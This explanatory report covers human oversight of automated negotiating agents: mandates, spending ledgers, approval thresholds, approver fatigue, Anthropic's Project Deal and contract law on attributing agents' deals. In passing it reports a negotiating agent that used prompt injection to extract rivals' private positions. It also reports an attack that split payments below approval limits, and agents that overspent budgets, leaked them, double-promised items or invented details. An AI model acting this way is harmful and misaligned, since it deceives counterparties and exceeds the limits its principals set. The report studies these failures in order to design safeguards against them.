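# Human oversight of automated negotiating agents: logs, kill switches and self-termination

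## What automated negotiating agents do and who supervises them

An automated negotiating agent is a computer program that bargains over price and other terms for a person or a firm. Large companies use them to buy from suppliers, and some online marketplaces offer them to people selling second-hand goods. Some agents only suggest the next move to a human. Others make offers, accept counteroffers and close deals while nobody is watching, and these need a kind of supervision that a human buyer does not. Somebody has to set their limits beforehand, check later what they did, and be able to stop them while offers are still open.

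A manufacturer that needs 1,000 units of a component might authorise its agent to buy them at up to $50 each, $50,000 in total, by 17:00 on Friday. These limits form the agent's mandate, the range of terms it may accept. The agent then bargains with suppliers A, B and C at the same time.

### How a negotiation runs

Most research on automated negotiation assumes that the two sides take turns. One side opens with an offer, and the other can accept it, make a counteroffer or quit, according to *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011). For example, Supplier A might open at $56 a unit and the agent might answer with $44. A can then accept the $44, come back with $53 or leave. This continues until one side accepts or quits, or the deadline passes. The deadline may be a number of rounds or a time on the clock, according to *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning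 Based Strategies* (2021). The manufacturer's deadline is a time on the clock.

Each side also has a reservation price, the worst price it would still accept, which for the agent is $50. Real deals also cover delivery dates and payment terms, so *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) uses a broader definition, the least favourable proposal that is still better than no agreement. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *reservation price* bases the number on a party's best alternative to the deal. If the manufacturer could order the same part from a catalogue at $50, it would have no reason to pay A $51.

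If supplier A will accept no less than $46 and the buyer's limit is $50, any price in that range suits both sides, and bargaining decides how they split the $4 difference. If A's minimum is $52, no deal is possible and the buyer's agent should walk away. Neither side knows the other's limit, and each does better by hiding its own. For example, a supplier that learns the buyer will pay $50 has little reason to offer $47.

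A deadline can favor whoever makes the last offer. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* models two parties dividing a pie that shrinks with every round. Suppose there are two rounds and the pie loses 10% of its value after the first. Whoever proposes in the second round can claim practically all of what is left, because the other party would otherwise get nothing. The party that proposes first must therefore offer its counterpart 90% of the original pie, or the counterpart will wait. Few real suppliers reason this precisely, but one that knows about the Friday 17:00 deadline can stall until 16:50 and then make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. That tactic is weaker while B and C are still negotiating, which is a good reason to bargain with all three.

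It also creates a problem, because turn-taking rules govern only one pair of parties at a time. They don't prevent the agent from accepting both A's $49 and B's $48 within the same minute and buying 2,000 units. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) observed the seller's version of this mistake in a simulated marketplace of 100 agents, where accepting an offer did not reserve the item. All five language models they tested tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, under ordinary instructions and with no pressure to cheat.

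### Four roles, often fewer firms

The principal is the person or firm for whom the agent negotiates. The operator runs the agent and can change or stop it. The software supplier builds the agent, and the counterparty is the other side of the negotiation, human or software. The distinction matters because the operator may not be the one that pays for a bad deal.

*FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of the same name that bargains for individual sellers on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The seller is the principal and the buyer is the counterparty. Alibaba's staff built the agent, and it runs on Alibaba's marketplace, so one company is software supplier, operator and host to both sides.

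Pactum, a company founded in Estonia in 2019 that sells negotiation software to large corporations, instead splits the operator's job with its clients. Clients launch and manage negotiations through their own interface. Korjus, writing as Pactum's chief executive in *The Required Components of Autonomous Negotiations Platform*, explains that Pactum's staff configure each client's settings, including threshold values, and step in when a client or supplier needs manual help. A client that wants to stop a negotiation at short notice therefore needs to know which of the two firms can do it.

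| Role | Seller on Xianyu | Walmart using Pactum | The manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The seller | Walmart | The manufacturer |
| Operator | Alibaba | Walmart and Pactum, each in part | The manufacturer's purchasing department |
| Software supplier | Alibaba | Pactum | An outside software company |
| Counterparty | The buyer | A Walmart supplier | A, B and C |

### Scripted bots and language models

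In a scripted bot, people write the possible paths of the conversation in advance and fixed rules calculate each offer. According to Korjus, Pactum's system works largely this way. The client lists the negotiable terms and how much each is worth to it. The system then uses its rules to search a very large number of possible contracts for a good counteroffer. Sometimes it offers several packages of equal value to the client, and the supplier's choice among them shows what the supplier cares about. Language models play a supporting role by adding data to supplier profiles, looking for negotiation opportunities and personalising messages.

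Such tools give the same offer whenever they get the same inputs, but they can still produce surprises, because a mistyped threshold will result in the same bad offer to every supplier on the list. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* calls their outcomes "deterministic" but goes too far in concluding that surprises are impossible.

An agent built on a language model works from instructions in ordinary language, and the model itself may decide what to offer and when to accept. Martin Rand, a co-founder of Pactum, once ruled this out. He objected that the other side could talk a language model into revealing the secrets of the company it represents, such as the manufacturer's $50. His objection appears in *Using AI to Reach Agreement*, for which Lyons interviewed him on behalf of Docusign, an investor in Pactum.

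Rand's verdict on the technology is now out of date, though the objection still has force. In the competition behind *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), people wrote and refined instructions for language-model negotiators, which then bargained with one another in about 120,000 negotiations. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports on MIT research with more than 180,000 such negotiations. One of the strong performers used prompt injection, writing messages that the opposing model would treat as instructions, to trick other agents into disclosing their private positions.

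Language models also make plain commercial errors. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found agents overspending and agreeing to unreasonable deals in simulated consumer purchases. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models over a supply contract and deliberately left out the approval steps and cost checks that real purchasing systems have. The weakest class of models accepted a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle class and zero for the strongest. Stronger models evidently avoid bad arithmetic, but in the marketplace that Wang and colleagues built they made the same mistake of double promising as weaker ones, so a firm that chooses a better model still needs to supervise it.

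In practice, the two types blend. FishBargain's language model chooses a move from a short list that includes proposing, countering, rejecting and closing the deal, and a separate component picks the price within upper and lower bounds. Labels don't reliably show how an agent works. Liang and Xu describe Pactum's products as language-model agents, while Korjus says that rules determine the offers. A supervisor needs to know which component sets the price and which one can accept a deal.

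### Walmart's pilot and the systems of 2026

Walmart was Pactum's first customer, and its pilot remains the most cited deployment. *Harvard Business Review* described it in 2022, and ProcureCon Supply Chain's *Here's How Walmart Used an AI Chatbot to Automate Supplier Negotiations* relays that account. The pilot lasted three months and involved 89 suppliers, five buyers, and finance, treasury and legal staff from Walmart Canada. It covered goods and services that Walmart uses but does not sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of suppliers against a target of 20%, in 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and gained an average of 35 extra days to pay. It is unclear from this account whether the 64% refers to the 89 suppliers or to 100 that Walmart invited, a difference of about seven deals.

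Walmart later closed agreements with 68% of the suppliers it approached. Estimates of the savings vary. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, from April 2023, repeats Pactum's figures of 2,000 simultaneous supplier negotiations and an average saving of 3%. MIT Sloan Management Review puts Walmart's average at 7% to 10%. The estimates may cover different purchases, and any saving depends on the baseline price, so the 3% is best read as Pactum's claim.

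Most figures on the scale of these systems in 2026 again come from the companies selling them. Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* reports more than 50 large customers with $55 billion of spending under management. According to Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach*, one of its products, which approaches many suppliers with the same request, has run over 50,000 negotiations. Pactum's *How Honeywell is Running Autonomous Procurement at Enterprise Scale* reports that the industrial group has concluded more than 2,500 negotiations across nearly $500 million of spending, one of which saved $65,000 without any buyer taking part. Vertice (2026), which sells an agent for software purchases, claims more than 4,000 negotiations and $500 million of spending.

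The savings on each deal are small. Pactum reports that one European manufacturer has completed over 11,000 negotiations on $131 million of spending and saved $1.2 million. That is roughly $12,000 of spending per negotiation and a saving of just under 1%, or about $110. A saving that small doesn't justify paying a buyer to spend an afternoon on the deal. It also makes having a person check each deal unattractive, which is why so much of the human work happens before the negotiation starts.

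### What people do before, during and after

Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, describes how Pactum's negotiation experts asked each client what it wanted on price, delivery, payment dates and quality, which of these it would trade against the others, and which limits it could not cross. The client's buyers also choose which suppliers to approach, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. Pactum and the client can also agree on triggers, so that a 30% fall in the price of dairy, for instance, automatically starts a round of talks.

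The buyer does not take part once the negotiation begins. Pactum's *Can AI Really Negotiate?* (2026) advertises up to 10,000 simultaneous negotiations, far more than anyone could follow. The company promises that the software will pass anything outside the client's limits to a human and that buyers can watch progress on a dashboard. This arrangement catches an agent that breaks a limit, but it does not catch a limit that was set wrongly, because every offer within that limit will look normal.

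Companies differ most in how they supervise the end of a negotiation. Revilla and Saenz (2025) report in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that a human expert approves the final agreement at the shipping company Maersk, while Walmart lets its system settle replenishment terms for some low-margin goods without human approval. Korjus says Pactum's clients use both arrangements. A buyer may want to pick the winner after three suppliers have reached agreements, but be content to let a $1,000 purchase go through without approval. The software then draws up the contract and sends it to both parties to sign.

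Accounts differ on how much autonomy companies grant negotiating agents. In *Negotiating with a robot*, published by the Dutch research institute CWI, its researcher Tim Baarslag described the software then in use as an adviser, with a human having the final say on price and acceptance. Baarslag expected that to change gradually, and at Walmart it has. Newer vendors still start cautiously. 鲍, in *a16z对话*, reports an October 2026 interview with Vladimir Keil, head of the purchasing start-up Lio, who said that no customer trusts a fully autonomous negotiator on the first day. At first a person confirms every round. Customers then raise the agent's limit from thousands of dollars to tens and even hundreds of thousands. In the AI company Anthropic's experiment Project Deal, by contrast, agents traded employees' real belongings with no human in the loop from the start.

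The manufacturer is somewhere in the middle. Its buyer enters the limits on Monday and may hear nothing more until a contract arrives for signature. By then the agent may already have accepted A's price in writing. Whether A can hold the manufacturer to that price depends on attribution, the legal rule that treats an automated system's action as a particular person's.

Five terms describe what people can do about such an agent, and what it can do to itself:

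- Approval is a human's consent to a particular commitment before the agent makes it.
- Logging is the keeping of a record from which others can reconstruct what the agent did, on what information and under whose authority.
- Stopping is a human's use of a control outside the agent to end its ability to act.
- Self-termination is the agent's ending of its own operation under a preset rule, such as one that takes effect at 17:00 on Friday.
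- Self-deletion is the erasure of the agent's code, memory, credentials or records when it ends.

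## Limits and human approval before a deal

The mandate must state limits that an experienced human buyer would already know. The manufacturer's mandate must fix the quantity at 1,000 units, because an agent given only a price limit and a total limit could buy 1,250 units at $40 without breaking either. The total should include delivery and tax, or a $50 part may cost $53 by the time it reaches the factory.

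Permitted terms are easier to forget than price limits. Someone has to decide which delivery dates and payment periods the agent may accept, how long a contract may run, and whether the agent may commit to a single supplier. For example, paying $49 with a compulsory three-year renewal is probably worse than paying $52 once.

Other limits concern the agent's conduct. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a written specification for software built around language-model agents. The specification lists the data each agent may read, the outside parties it may contact, how long it may run and the points at which a human must step in. In the paper's procurement example, the agent needs to know that stock is running low so it can bargain sensibly, but it must not tell the supplier.

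### Limits in a prompt and limits in software

The simplest way to set a limit is to write it into the agent's instructions. Zhu and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving each buyer agent a budget and telling it to accept only deals within it. No separate software enforced the rule. Nine language models bargained over 50 real products, including vehicles, electronics and real estate, at five budget levels ranging from 20% below the seller's wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

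Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-3.5 did so in 6.3%. OpenAI's o3, the strongest negotiator of the nine models, overspent in 2.7%. At that rate, a firm running 10,000 negotiations would exceed its budget 270 times. All the overspending happened when the budget was below the retail price, and at the lowest budget level the right move was to walk away.

Generous budgets caused a different problem: buyers with more money bargained less hard. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the loosest budgets than with the tightest. Some agents paid more than the retail price, often after the seller asked about the budget early on and the buyer's agent disclosed it, despite an instruction to keep it private unless necessary. Other agents, mostly weaker ones with small budgets, kept haggling until the 30-round limit even though the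 seller had already named its final price.

A budget check can't catch an overpayment that stays within the budget. Keeping the real ceiling from the agent is a partial remedy. The manufacturer could tell its agent to aim for $46 and store the $50 limit in separate software, so that no supplier could coax the figure out of the agent. The agent would then turn down some acceptable offers or repeatedly ask for permission to pay more, so this suits purchases where a human buyer is available to answer.

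The models in that experiment are now old, and newer ones do better. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language-model agents in 1,800 price negotiations each, against a programmed counterparty whose hidden limits the researchers knew. The leading models closed nearly every possible deal, but they differed in how much of the available gain they captured and how reliably they followed the rules, including the rule against agreeing to a price beyond their own limit.

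The zero that Liang and Xu reported for the strongest models came from bargaining between copies of the same model. When they paired top models from different companies, 3 of 1,440 negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, all with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller. A failure rate that low hardly matters for a $1,000 purchase, but nobody knows beforehand which negotiation will fail, and a program that compares two numbers costs almost nothing to run.

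Luo and Leon-Garcia's design puts such a program between the agent and everyone else. The agent proposes an action, and the program checks it against the specification, then allows it, blocks it, edits it or passes it to a human. If the manufacturer's agent tries to offer A $52, the program blocks the offer before A sees it. The researchers built a prototype and ran a supply-chain scenario on it 25 times, deliberately showing the agents tools they had no permission to use. The agents proposed 86 forbidden actions, and the program let none through. Luo and Leon-Garcia don't present this as a security test, and it used their own scenario, but it illustrates the difference between what an agent attempts and what the program lets it do.

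The arrangement works only if the agent has no other way to contact suppliers. An agent that also has an email account can send A a higher price directly. Free text is also a problem, because the agent might enter $48 in the price field of an offer but hint in the covering message that the buyer could pay $52. Software can check a number with certainty, but judging whether a sentence reveals the Friday deadline requires another language model, which will sometimes be wrong. A firm can reduce the problem by agreeing with its suppliers that only the structured form counts as an offer.

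Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested software that checks each message before the counterparty receives it. With the check, outcomes varied less for both models they tested. Giving the agents a structured protocol also raised the success rate to 100%, from about 97% for one model and 93% for the other. With 30 trials per condition, that is one or two more deals, so the steadier outcomes are the more useful result.

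Counterparties may also try to manipulate the agent, as in the prompt injection that PYMNTS reported. A numerical limit outside the agent still applies, whatever they persuade the agent to believe.

### Three offers and one budget

A limit on each deal does not limit the total across deals. Suppose the agent sends firm offers to suppliers A, B and C, each for 1,000 units at $50 per unit. Each offer is worth $50,000 and passes the checks on price, quantity and value. If all three suppliers accept, the manufacturer owes $150,000 for 3,000 units. Its exposure, the total it could owe if the suppliers accepted every outstanding offer, is three times its $50,000 budget.

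The agent's plan may depend on most suppliers refusing. If three suppliers each have an independent 30% chance of accepting, the chance that at least two accept is about 22%. A buyer in a hurry might knowingly run that risk, but an agent should not run it by default.

The remedy is to reserve money before each offer goes out. The software that enforces the limits keeps a ledger of what the firm has spent and what it has reserved for outstanding offers. It lets a new offer through only if

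spent + reserved + new offer ≤ $50,000.

The manufacturer's week might then look like this:

| Event | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts on Monday | $0 | $50,000 |
| Firm offer to C: 1,000 units at $45 | $45,000 | $5,000 |
| The agent proposes 1,000 units at $46 to B, and the software refuses | $45,000 | $5,000 |
| C declines | $0 | $50,000 |
| Firm offer to A: 1,000 units at $48 | $48,000 | $2,000 |

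The software must check the balance and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise it could check the balance for A and B at the same moment, find $50,000 free both times, and release both offers. Luo and Leon-Garcia point out that systems running in several places face a related difficulty, because every checkpoint needs the same up-to-date view of the shared budget.

The ledger should free the money only when the supplier can no longer accept, normally after a refusal or an expiry date. Every firm offer needs an expiry date, because an offer without one could tie up the budget permanently. Withdrawing an offer is a less reliable reason to free the money, because the supplier may have already sent an acceptance. Quantity needs a separate ledger, because with $5,000 left after the offer to C, the agent could still order 100 unneeded units from B.

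Reservation slows bargaining, since B has to wait while C decides. The agent could split the order, offering 400 units to A and 300 each to B and C. It could also ask all three for firm offers. A supplier's offer creates no exposure for the manufacturer until the agent accepts it, so requesting offers is usually the safest way to bargain with several suppliers at once. The drawback is that the suppliers name their prices first.

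Small purchases also need a limit on their combined total. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested an attack that split one payment into pieces, each too small to need approval. The attack succeeded every time until the researchers added such a limit.

### Approval of every deal, some deals or none

Even when a mandate has good limits, someone must still decide which deals need a person's consent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common arrangements. A human "in the loop" approves each decision. A human "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases. A human "over the loop" sets the objectives and later reviews the overall results.

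At Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement. Revilla and Saenz report that the company used AI negotiation for freight services, both within existing agreements and to obtain quotes where it had none, and that the system got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. Walmart's replenishment deals, by contrast, need no human approval. This is reasonable for cheap items that a company buys often, because the buyer has plenty of past prices to compare and a single poor deal costs little.

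Luo and Leon-Garcia's procurement design lets routine reorders go through without human approval. If a supplier proposes a multi-year exclusive contract beyond the agent's approval threshold, the software intercepts it and asks the procurement director to decide. The director sees the proposed terms, the evidence about the supplier, the market analysis and the rule that triggered the request, and can approve, reject or change the deal. The design is a proposal. In the prototype's test runs, a script approved every request, so the tests provide no evidence about how well a real director would decide.

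An approval threshold should not depend on value alone, because a $9,000 contract can contain an exclusivity clause that costs far more than $9,000. The manufacturer might require approval for any commitment above $25,000, and for any deal that involves a new supplier, exclusivity or a term longer than a year, whatever its value. Its order for 1,000 units exceeds $25,000 at any realistic price, so a buyer would have to approve it.

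The timing of that approval matters at least as much as the threshold. A human has to approve a firm offer before the agent sends it, because by the signing stage A may already have accepted a firm offer of $48,000. Approving the final agreement, as Maersk does, gives full control only if everything the agent sent earlier was clearly provisional.

Somebody must also decide what happens when the approver does not answer. If a request arrives at 16:50 on Friday while the approver is in a meeting, treating silence as refusal may leave the factory without its parts, but treating it as consent means that nobody approved the deal. A better arrangement is to name a second person who can decide and have the agent send its request on Friday morning.

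Reviewing completed deals comes too late to prevent mistakes in them, but it can reveal a mistake that no single approval would catch. Even firms that approve every deal therefore need such reviews. If supplier after supplier settles at $49.90, the $50 limit has probably leaked or was set too high. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's example, an agent that accepts unusually thin margins from new suppliers over a quarter loses some of its autonomy and has its threshold lowered.

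### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives the fullest account of agents trading without any human approval. In December 2025 the company ran a week-long marketplace for 69 employees in its San Francisco office, each with a budget of $100. Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, their prices and their preferred negotiating style. Their answers became their agent's instructions.

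The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals in the office chat system. They never consulted their owners while bargaining or before accepting a deal. They struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, across more than 500 listed items, and the employees later met to hand over the goods. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic ran the marketplace four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus runs was the real one, but participants learned this only after they had judged the results of all four.

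Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each in the mixed runs. A broken folding bike sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did, with the same buyer both times. A lab-grown ruby sold for $35 through Haiku and $65 through Opus.

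The participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. This split is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the experiment can't rule out that some sensed a difference, but it shows that a gap of about 20% of the median price need not be obvious to the person who pays it.

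Anthropic found that the choice of model mattered more than instructions on bargaining style. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on the prices it achieved once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

The agents knew little about their owners. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, invented details about moving into a new home. The authors say in a footnote that the set-up does not reflect how they think agents should operate in the real world. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues for small sums, and a supplier with a quarterly target would have been less friendly.

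### What an approver can notice

The snowboard's owner would have stopped that purchase if he had been asked to approve it, because he knew something that the agent didn't. A knowledgeable approver can also catch errors that are visible in a single deal, such as a wrong delivery date, a clause that company policy forbids or a supplier with a bad reputation.

A poor price is harder to spot. The seller who got $38 for the bike could not tell from that deal alone that another agent would have got $65. The two prices can be compared only because Anthropic ran the same market several times, which no firm can do. A buyer asked to approve A at $48, under a limit of $50, will probably think the price looks fine even if A would have settled for $46.

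An approver can therefore catch a poor price only if they have something to compare it with. The manufacturer's approval request should show the latest prices from B and C, what the firm paid last time and how far A has moved from its opening price. Bargaining with three suppliers gives the approver prices to compare, even when two of them never come close to winning the order. Where there is only one supplier and no price history, human approval does little to prevent a poor price, and the firm might do better to pay for a stronger model.

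### Tired approvers and trusting ones

People also approve things they would have rejected if they had looked properly. The largest measurement so far comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default for permission before running many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users weren't checking properly.

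The company therefore had a research firm run a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was arguing for its own automated check, and the testers had less to lose than a real programmer because they were not working on their own projects. A purchasing manager approving a $48,000 deal may well take more care. The decline within each session is harder to explain away, since the testers had no more at stake at the start than at the end.

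Similar problems occur in real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases the request showed a command without making its effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent. Before a firm raises an agent's limit because its buyer has approved the last 200 deals, it should find out whether the buyer read them.

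Automation bias is a separate problem from fatigue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. In a randomised experiment described in the report, 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

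Expertise only partly protects people from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Real systems may err less often than this simulated one, but a negotiating agent that makes a run of good deals before a bad one builds trust in the same way.

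*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), however, compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. One group followed incorrect advice in only 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%. A high rejection rate therefore does not prove that an approver is reviewing deals carefully. A distrustful approver also costs a purchasing department money by turning down good deals or reopening them until the supplier gives up.

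A firm can test whether its approvers review proposals carefully. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy states. It suggests measuring how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting proposals that contain a material error and blocking them before they can take effect. For example, the manufacturer could ask its buyer to approve an offer for 10,000 units instead of 1,000, with the system set not to send it. If the buyer approves it in four seconds, the firm has no effective human approval, even if it has set the approval threshold correctly.

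### The case for fewer approvals

The strongest reason to ask people for approval less often is that they then consider each request carefully. Claude Code's users rejected only 3% of requests about individual commands, but 39% of the agent's plans. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a routine command, but they suggest that people do engage with a question about the whole task. In a negotiation, that means asking people to approve the order and leaving the individual counteroffers to the agent.

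Too many requests can also lead users to stop reviewing them at all. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed the permission requests or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, the company found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Flagged sessions are not a fair sample of all sessions, and users may choose manual approval for riskier work, so the gap may partly reflect the tasks. It is still evidence against the assumption that manual approval makes an agent safer.

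Users can approve fewer of an agent's steps without supervising it less. An Anthropic study described in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* found that experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks. A buyer could watch negotiations from a dashboard and interrupt the agent in the same way, if there are few enough negotiations to watch.

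Then there is the cost. Three minutes of review for each of 10,000 negotiations adds up to 500 hours of work.

A rough calculation shows where an approval threshold might go. Suppose 5% of the agent's 1,000-unit deals are bad, and each bad deal costs the manufacturer $4,000 because it pays $50 a unit when it could have paid $46. The average loss is then $200 a deal. An approver who catches half of the bad deals saves an average of $100 per deal reviewed. One who catches 13.6%, like the testers in the coding experiment, saves about $27, which may not pay for half an hour of a buyer's time. Helping approvers catch more bad deals can therefore save more than having them review more deals.

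This argument holds only if software enforces the limits. The loss stops at $4,000 because the agent cannot pay more than $50 or buy twice. Without that enforcement, one unreviewed mistake could cost $100,000 in surplus parts. Many products lack such protection. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that the commercial agents it examined rely heavily on asking the user, and that often the only alternative is a language model that approves actions under rules the user can barely influence. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes because its automated check can fail.

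The manufacturer's agent can sensibly ask for approval once, for the whole order, before it makes A a firm offer, and include the latest prices from B and C in the request. The agent can handle the earlier counteroffers alone, as long as each is either provisional or covered by the ledger.

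## When a deal binds the person or firm the agent acts for

Suppose a faulty update disables both the price check and the approval step, and the manufacturer's agent accepts supplier A's offer of 1,000 units at $55 each, although its mandate allowed at most $50. Nobody at the manufacturer saw the deal before A received the acceptance. To decide whether the manufacturer owes A $55,000, a court must first settle attribution, or whose act the agent's message was.

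The fullest set of rules on this comes from UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model legislation for international trade. It adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and later published the text with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law is a template that has no force until a country enacts it, and each country can change it or leave parts out.

### Whoever uses the agent

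Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed the steps that formed it. The manufacturer therefore can't escape the $55 deal by showing that nobody looked at it. Article 5 removes only that objection, so if the manufacturer and A had agreed earlier that every order needs a human signature, that agreement would still count.

Article 7 lets the parties agree on their own procedure for attributing the system's actions, for example in a framework contract or marketplace rules. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome is not enough to deny attribution, so the manufacturer can't argue that only the agent agreed to $55.

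It can be unclear who "uses" a system. Under the guide, the user is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged by factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the manufacturer's case, these factors all identify the same party. They conflict for a seller on Xianyu, because Alibaba runs the bargaining agent but the seller receives the money. The seller is probably the user, since the sale is the seller's own, but a seller with little control over the agent could argue otherwise.

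The guide describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. A US appeals court took a similar view in August 2026, in a dispute over a shopping agent that the AI company Perplexity offered for use on Amazon (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*). The court lifted an order against Perplexity, reasoning that the agent was a tool and that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers. The ruling concerned computer-access law and left Amazon free to bring contract claims, so it doesn't decide who owes what under a purchase.

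Attributing the deal to the manufacturer also does not settle who finally bears the loss. The manufacturer may have a claim against the software company that sent out the faulty update, depending on their contract. Supplier A does not have to wait for the outcome of that claim.

### When the other side should have known

Article 8 offers a way out of some unexpected deals. It is optional, because some of the drafters thought that existing contract law could already handle the problem. Where a country adopts it, the counterparty can't rely on an agent's action if two conditions hold:

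- the party that used the agent could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the counterparty knew, or ought to have known, that the other side did not expect it.

The $55 deal raises problems under both. The manufacturer would point to its $50 limit, but the test is what it could reasonably have expected, and overspending is a known fault of language-model agents, as Zhu and colleagues found. A court might well decide that a firm using such an agent should expect an occasional bad price.

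The other condition is even harder to meet. A opened at $56, so $55 looks to A like a small concession that the buyer accepted. The manufacturer hid its $50 limit from A to bargain better, and that secrecy now makes the deal harder to undo. The manufacturer's case would be much stronger at $550 a unit, because any supplier of the part would suspect a misplaced digit.

Article 8 covers programming errors, transmission errors and outside interference, as well as systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result. If A had obtained the $55 price by prompt injection, it could hardly claim to have thought the manufacturer expected that price. The manufacturer would still have to show that it could not reasonably have expected such an attack, which becomes harder as the technique becomes better known. The manufacturer might do better to rely on the ordinary law on fraud.

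### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), five judges of the Singapore Court of Appeal applied ordinary contract law to a much more extreme case. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing orders on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed those orders. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing orders, and over six days the market emptied of them.

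Quoine's software then calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans, and it bought ether, a cryptocurrency, on their behalf at the best price available. The trading firm B2C2 had programmed its own software to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each whenever it had too few market prices to work from. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

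B2C2 won its contract claim. Quoine's terms made a filled order irreversible, and the majority found no mistake that could undo the trades. Both programs had done what their programmers intended. The two customers had been wrong about how reliably the exchange would work rather than about the terms of a contract.

The majority also considered what B2C2 knew. Because no human took part in the trades, it looked at the knowledge of the programmer, B2C2 director Maxime Boonen. The court would have had to find that Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the price, and that he set out to exploit this. It accepted the trial judge's finding that he inserted the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect the firm from unexpected events.

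Jonathan Mance dissented, describing computers as "outworkers, not overlords". He thought the court should consider what a human trader would have concluded on seeing the trades, which was that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades, since no third party had yet acquired rights in the bitcoin.

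The majority's approach protects people who need to know that a trade is final, and it suits programs that always give the same output for the same input, but it fits language models less well. Nobody programmed the manufacturer's agent to accept $55, so a judge can learn little about that price from the programmer's state of mind. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule that would infer a party's intention from the design of its system and the circumstances in which the party started it, but they left the matter to judges.

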